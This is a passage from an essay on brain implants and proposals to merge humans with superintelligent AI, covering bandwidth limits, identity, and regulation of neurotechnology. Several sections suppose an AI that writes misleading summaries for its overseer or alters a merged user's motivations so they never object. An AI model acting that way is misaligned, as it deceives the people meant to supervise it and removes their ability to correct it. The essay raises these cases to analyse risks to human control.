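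Implants can also stop working well. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh received the first Neuralink implant in 2024, some of its threads pulled out of his brain, leaving the implant with fewer working electrodes, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. A woman in Utrecht relied on a different implant for more than three years as her only means of starting a conversation. Her control of it became unreliable, and she stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation, although engineers found no fault in the device.

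### Restoring an ability and adding a new one

Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor, which is a major gain for a man who had spent eight years tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth. Vance writes that while other people reach AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain", but he uses the cursor to question a chatbot and gets the same answer as anyone with a mouse. The implant restores his access to a computer but doesn't make him more intelligent than he was before his accident.

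An implant would count as an enhancement only if it let a healthy person do something better than they could with a keyboard, a microphone and the same AI. None of the implants in the table comes close. Even the fastest is about half the speed of ordinary speech, which a healthy person can already use to talk to an AI.

An implant designed for enhancement would also need its own trials, in people with no illness to justify the risk. Neuralink's VOICE study alone runs until October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*, and problems like the one in Utrecht can take years to appear. If the forecasters who expect superintelligence by 2030 are right, separate systems will become superintelligent well before people can merge with them, but the merger has a better chance if the sceptics are right.

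A superintelligence might quickly invent a better interface, as supporters could argue, but people would then be letting a system they could not check design a device that writes to their brains. That would be reasonable only if they already knew the system was aligned, in which case alignment would have removed the danger before anyone merged.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for implants is largely about bandwidth. He argues that people think quickly but communicate slowly, because they have to type with their thumbs or talk. A rough estimate in *Living Together* (2017) lends this some support: a computer performs about ten calculations for every bit it can communicate, while a human brain performs about 10,000 trillion.

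In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so it includes which key a typist presses but not small differences in how hard they press it.

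*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares a human processing limit of about 10 bits a second with the roughly one billion bits a second that arrive through the senses. It also gives a rate of 39 bits a second for speech, which is similar across 17 languages because speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that a limit near 10 bits applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which uses far more information. They may well be right, but people who want to stay in charge of a superintelligence will have to do it by deliberate thought. Both 10 and 40 bits a second are far below the hundred million bits a second of an ordinary home internet connection.

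An implant could raise the rate if muscles limit it, as they partly do for people with ALS. The man in Card and colleagues' study went from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make a sound and only mouthed the words. But Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that hardly depend on muscles, such as memorising and recognising things, which suggests that for healthy people the limit lies in the brain. They remark that Musk might as well use a telephone. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* is more cautious because all existing estimates come from people using natural bodies on fixed tasks, so an implant might do somewhat better. Still, a person has to form the next thought before any device can transmit it, and more electrodes may do little to speed that up.

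### A thousand copies and one reader

Suppose engineers overcome this limit for reading, and a person with an implant is in charge of a thousand copies of an AI. If each copy writes 50 words a second, together they produce 180 million words an hour. At 250 words a minute, an unaided person would need 12,000 hours to read one hour's output. If the implant made reading a hundred times faster, the person would still need 120 hours.

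After the first hour, the person with the implant is 119 hours behind. Reading without a break, they can check one word in 120, compared with one in 12,000 without the implant. Starting another 99,000 copies would cancel that improvement, and copying software is much easier than upgrading a brain.

Nobody runs an organisation by reading everything its staff write. A general commands an army by reading summaries and making a few important decisions, and a person could direct a thousand AI copies in the same way. But if AI writes the summaries and chooses which decisions are important enough to refer upward, the person's control depends on the AI's honesty and judgement, with or without an implant. A faster link would help people supervise systems that are mostly trustworthy, but it would not make an untrustworthy system safe, because the system could use the link to deliver more convincing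 reports.

### Who decides when the machine does most of the thinking

Supporters of merging may say that this example still treats the AI as separate, whereas in a true merger the machine's thinking would be part of the person's own. Bashkansky (2026) imagines an early version in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, and expects AI to become a "natural, joyful extension" of its user. Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, which trains models to turn brain signals into text without surgery.

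In the scene Bashkansky sets in 2027, a researcher wearing a headband is confused by the labels on some graphs. Conduit's model turns this vague reaction into a precise instruction and automatically sends it to an AI agent, which fixes the graphs. Later, the researcher makes coffee and briefly thinks about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate. The agent predicts that the researcher will want an updated graph for the lunch and starts making it.

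This would be pleasant to use, but it gives the machine a good deal of authority. The researcher never asked for the graph. One model inferred what the passing thought meant, and another selected the response. An unwanted graph does no harm, but the same arrangement could send an email that the user only imagined in anger, or sell shares because of a moment's worry. The man in Card and colleagues' study sees each sentence on a screen and can correct it, which keeps him in charge of what he says. Bashkansky's automatic sending, which makes the system fast, removes that check.

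Competition would pressure people to give up such checks. A trader who approves every transaction will usually be slower than one who lets the machine part act alone. In chess, a person working with a program could often beat the program alone for some years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, but engines are now so strong that a human partner rarely adds anything. A merged person who insists on using the slow biological part may likewise lose to a system without one.

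As with separate AI systems, one could test who has final authority in a merged person by looking at what happens when the parts disagree. Suppose the biological part wants to stop a plan that the machine part calculates should go ahead. If the biological part can reliably stop it, the person is in control, though somewhat slower to act. If it can't, the person has much less control. The test would fail if the device could also change what the biological part wants. An interface that stimulates brain areas involved in motivation might do this, and then the two parts would never disagree. A misaligned system would be more dangerous if it had access to people's brains.

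### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different problem in *Artificial You* (2019). She argues that someone who merges with AI, expecting to become cleverer, might not survive the process, and that the resulting being might be somebody else.

Kurzweil's optimism depends on the view that a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in a computer as well as in a brain. Schneider objects that a pattern can exist in two places. If a machine scanned your brain and built an exact copy while you were still alive, you and the copy could not be the same individual, since one could die while the other went home. Something could therefore have your pattern without being you. A defender of the pattern view could add that the pattern must continue along a single unbroken path, which rules out the copy. But a radical enhancement changes the pattern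 on purpose. If it replaces most of your memories and ways of thinking within a week, it is hard to say why the result would still be you.

If chips cannot support consciousness, someone who replaces their brain piece by piece will gradually stop experiencing anything, even though their body will still say that the upgrade went well. Schneider presents this as a risk rather than a prediction, and argues that people don't know which theory of the self is right and that a mistake could be fatal.

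A common reply is that the change could be gradual. Surgeons might replace one of your neurons each day with an artificial part that sends the same signals. It doesn't seem plausible that you would die on any single day, and your body already replaces much of its own material over the years. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that consciousness would probably survive such a process, because it would be very strange for experience to fade while the person went on believing and reporting that nothing had changed.

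The reply is fairly persuasive about replacement parts that do exactly what the old ones did, but much weaker about merging. Removing one grain at a time from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet eventually no heap is left, so the absence of a sharp line doesn't prove survival. Enhancements are also meant to do things the old parts could not. A slow enhancement might resemble growing up, which people survive although an adult thinks very differently from a small child. But nobody knows whether a superintelligence with a person's childhood memories would be the same person in that sense.

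Another reply draws on the extended mind, an idea Chalmers and Andy Clark proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, because he always has it with him and trusts it without question. If minds already extend into notebooks and phones, adding an AI need not replace the person, just as the notebook did not replace Otto.

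But Otto's notebook has no plans of its own. If it rewrote its entries to send him to a different museum, we would say somebody was manipulating Otto, not that his mind had grown. An AI that reliably serves its user's aims could perhaps be part of the user's mind, but one with its own aims is more like another person with access to the user's memory. So on this reply, the person's survival depends on alignment, just as control does.

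A brain-computer interface can let a paralysed person control a cursor without anyone first answering these questions. They become pressing only if the machine takes over much of a person's thinking, and by then it may be too late for the person to reconsider.

### What preparation would require

People with implants need many of the same protections whether or not a merger ever happens. Governments can develop them now, while there are a few hundred patients, instead of waiting until millions of customers depend on the devices.

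Someone who breaks into a brain implant might silence its user, record what they try to say or change the stimulation. Pacemakers have had a similar weakness. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 so that clinics could update their software, because an attacker within radio range could have altered how they worked. Makers of brain implants should have to build limits on stimulation into the hardware, where no software update can remove them, and give users a way to disconnect that doesn't rely on the device itself. Outside testers could check both safeguards.

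**Mental privacy.** Most speech implants decode attempted movement, so users can usually keep a thought private by not trying to say it. That protection is weakening. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that people with implants only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, and could sometimes detect numbers that participants were silently counting. They also demonstrated a decoder that ignores inner speech until the user thinks of a password. Card and colleagues gave their participant a "privacy mode" that stops the system from recording. Neither measure would prevent a company from using the data it does collect, so the law has to restrict that use.

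In 2021 Chile became the first country to require in its constitution that the law especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its supreme court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The case shows that a general principle can be enforced. But Girardi had helped to write the amendment and knew exactly what to sue for, and most customers won't know that. A regulator that inspects companies would protect customers better than a right they have to enforce themselves.

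UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers brain data and other data, such as eye movements, that a company could use to infer someone's mental state. UNESCO advises against non-medical use on children, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. The recommendation is not legally binding. It mainly serves as a model for national laws, and campaigners can hold their governments to it.

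A right to refuse or remove an implant has little value if people who exercise it lose their jobs. If implants ever made workers much faster, employers wouldn't need to require them, since they could promote the people who had them. The law could forbid employers to ask about implants, but it would be hard to enforce where the difference in performance was obvious.

Removal is partly a medical problem. Scar tissue can bind an electrode to the brain, so that removing it tears tissue or causes bleeding. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* reports that the industry has no common standard for removal. Before anyone receives a device, regulators could require its maker to show how surgeons will remove it. The problem would be worse for a merged person, because removal might take away memories and skills that existed only in the machine. A right to leave would require the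 device to keep copying what it stored into a form the person could use without it, if that is possible.

**Support when the maker fails.** Around 2020, the company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 blind people had received. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes. If Clark and Chalmers are right that a device can be part of a person's mind, the removal may have taken away part of hers.

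Xing and colleagues want patients to have a tested fallback before surgery. They find that existing work on abandoned patients supports planning in advance for support, removal and costs, but does not establish a universal legal rule. Governments could create one, for example by requiring companies to pay into a protected fund for every device they implant, enough to cover years of maintenance or a safe removal, and to leave their software and designs with a third party who could take over. This would make implants more expensive and might slow the field down, but without it patients would bear a risk they have no way of judging.

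**Fair access.** For implants that restore speech, fairness mostly means that health insurers pay for them, as many do for cochlear implants. UNESCO also asks governments to keep the technology affordable. Fairness is harder to achieve for implants that enhance people's abilities. If only the rich could afford to merge with a superintelligence, everyone else would lose about as much influence as if the system had stayed separate, but its power would belong to a few very capable people. Giving everyone an implant would remove that inequality but put great pressure on people who don't want one. A government could reduce the pressure by keeping public services, courts and elections fully usable by people without implants, much as it keeps paper forms for people without a computer.
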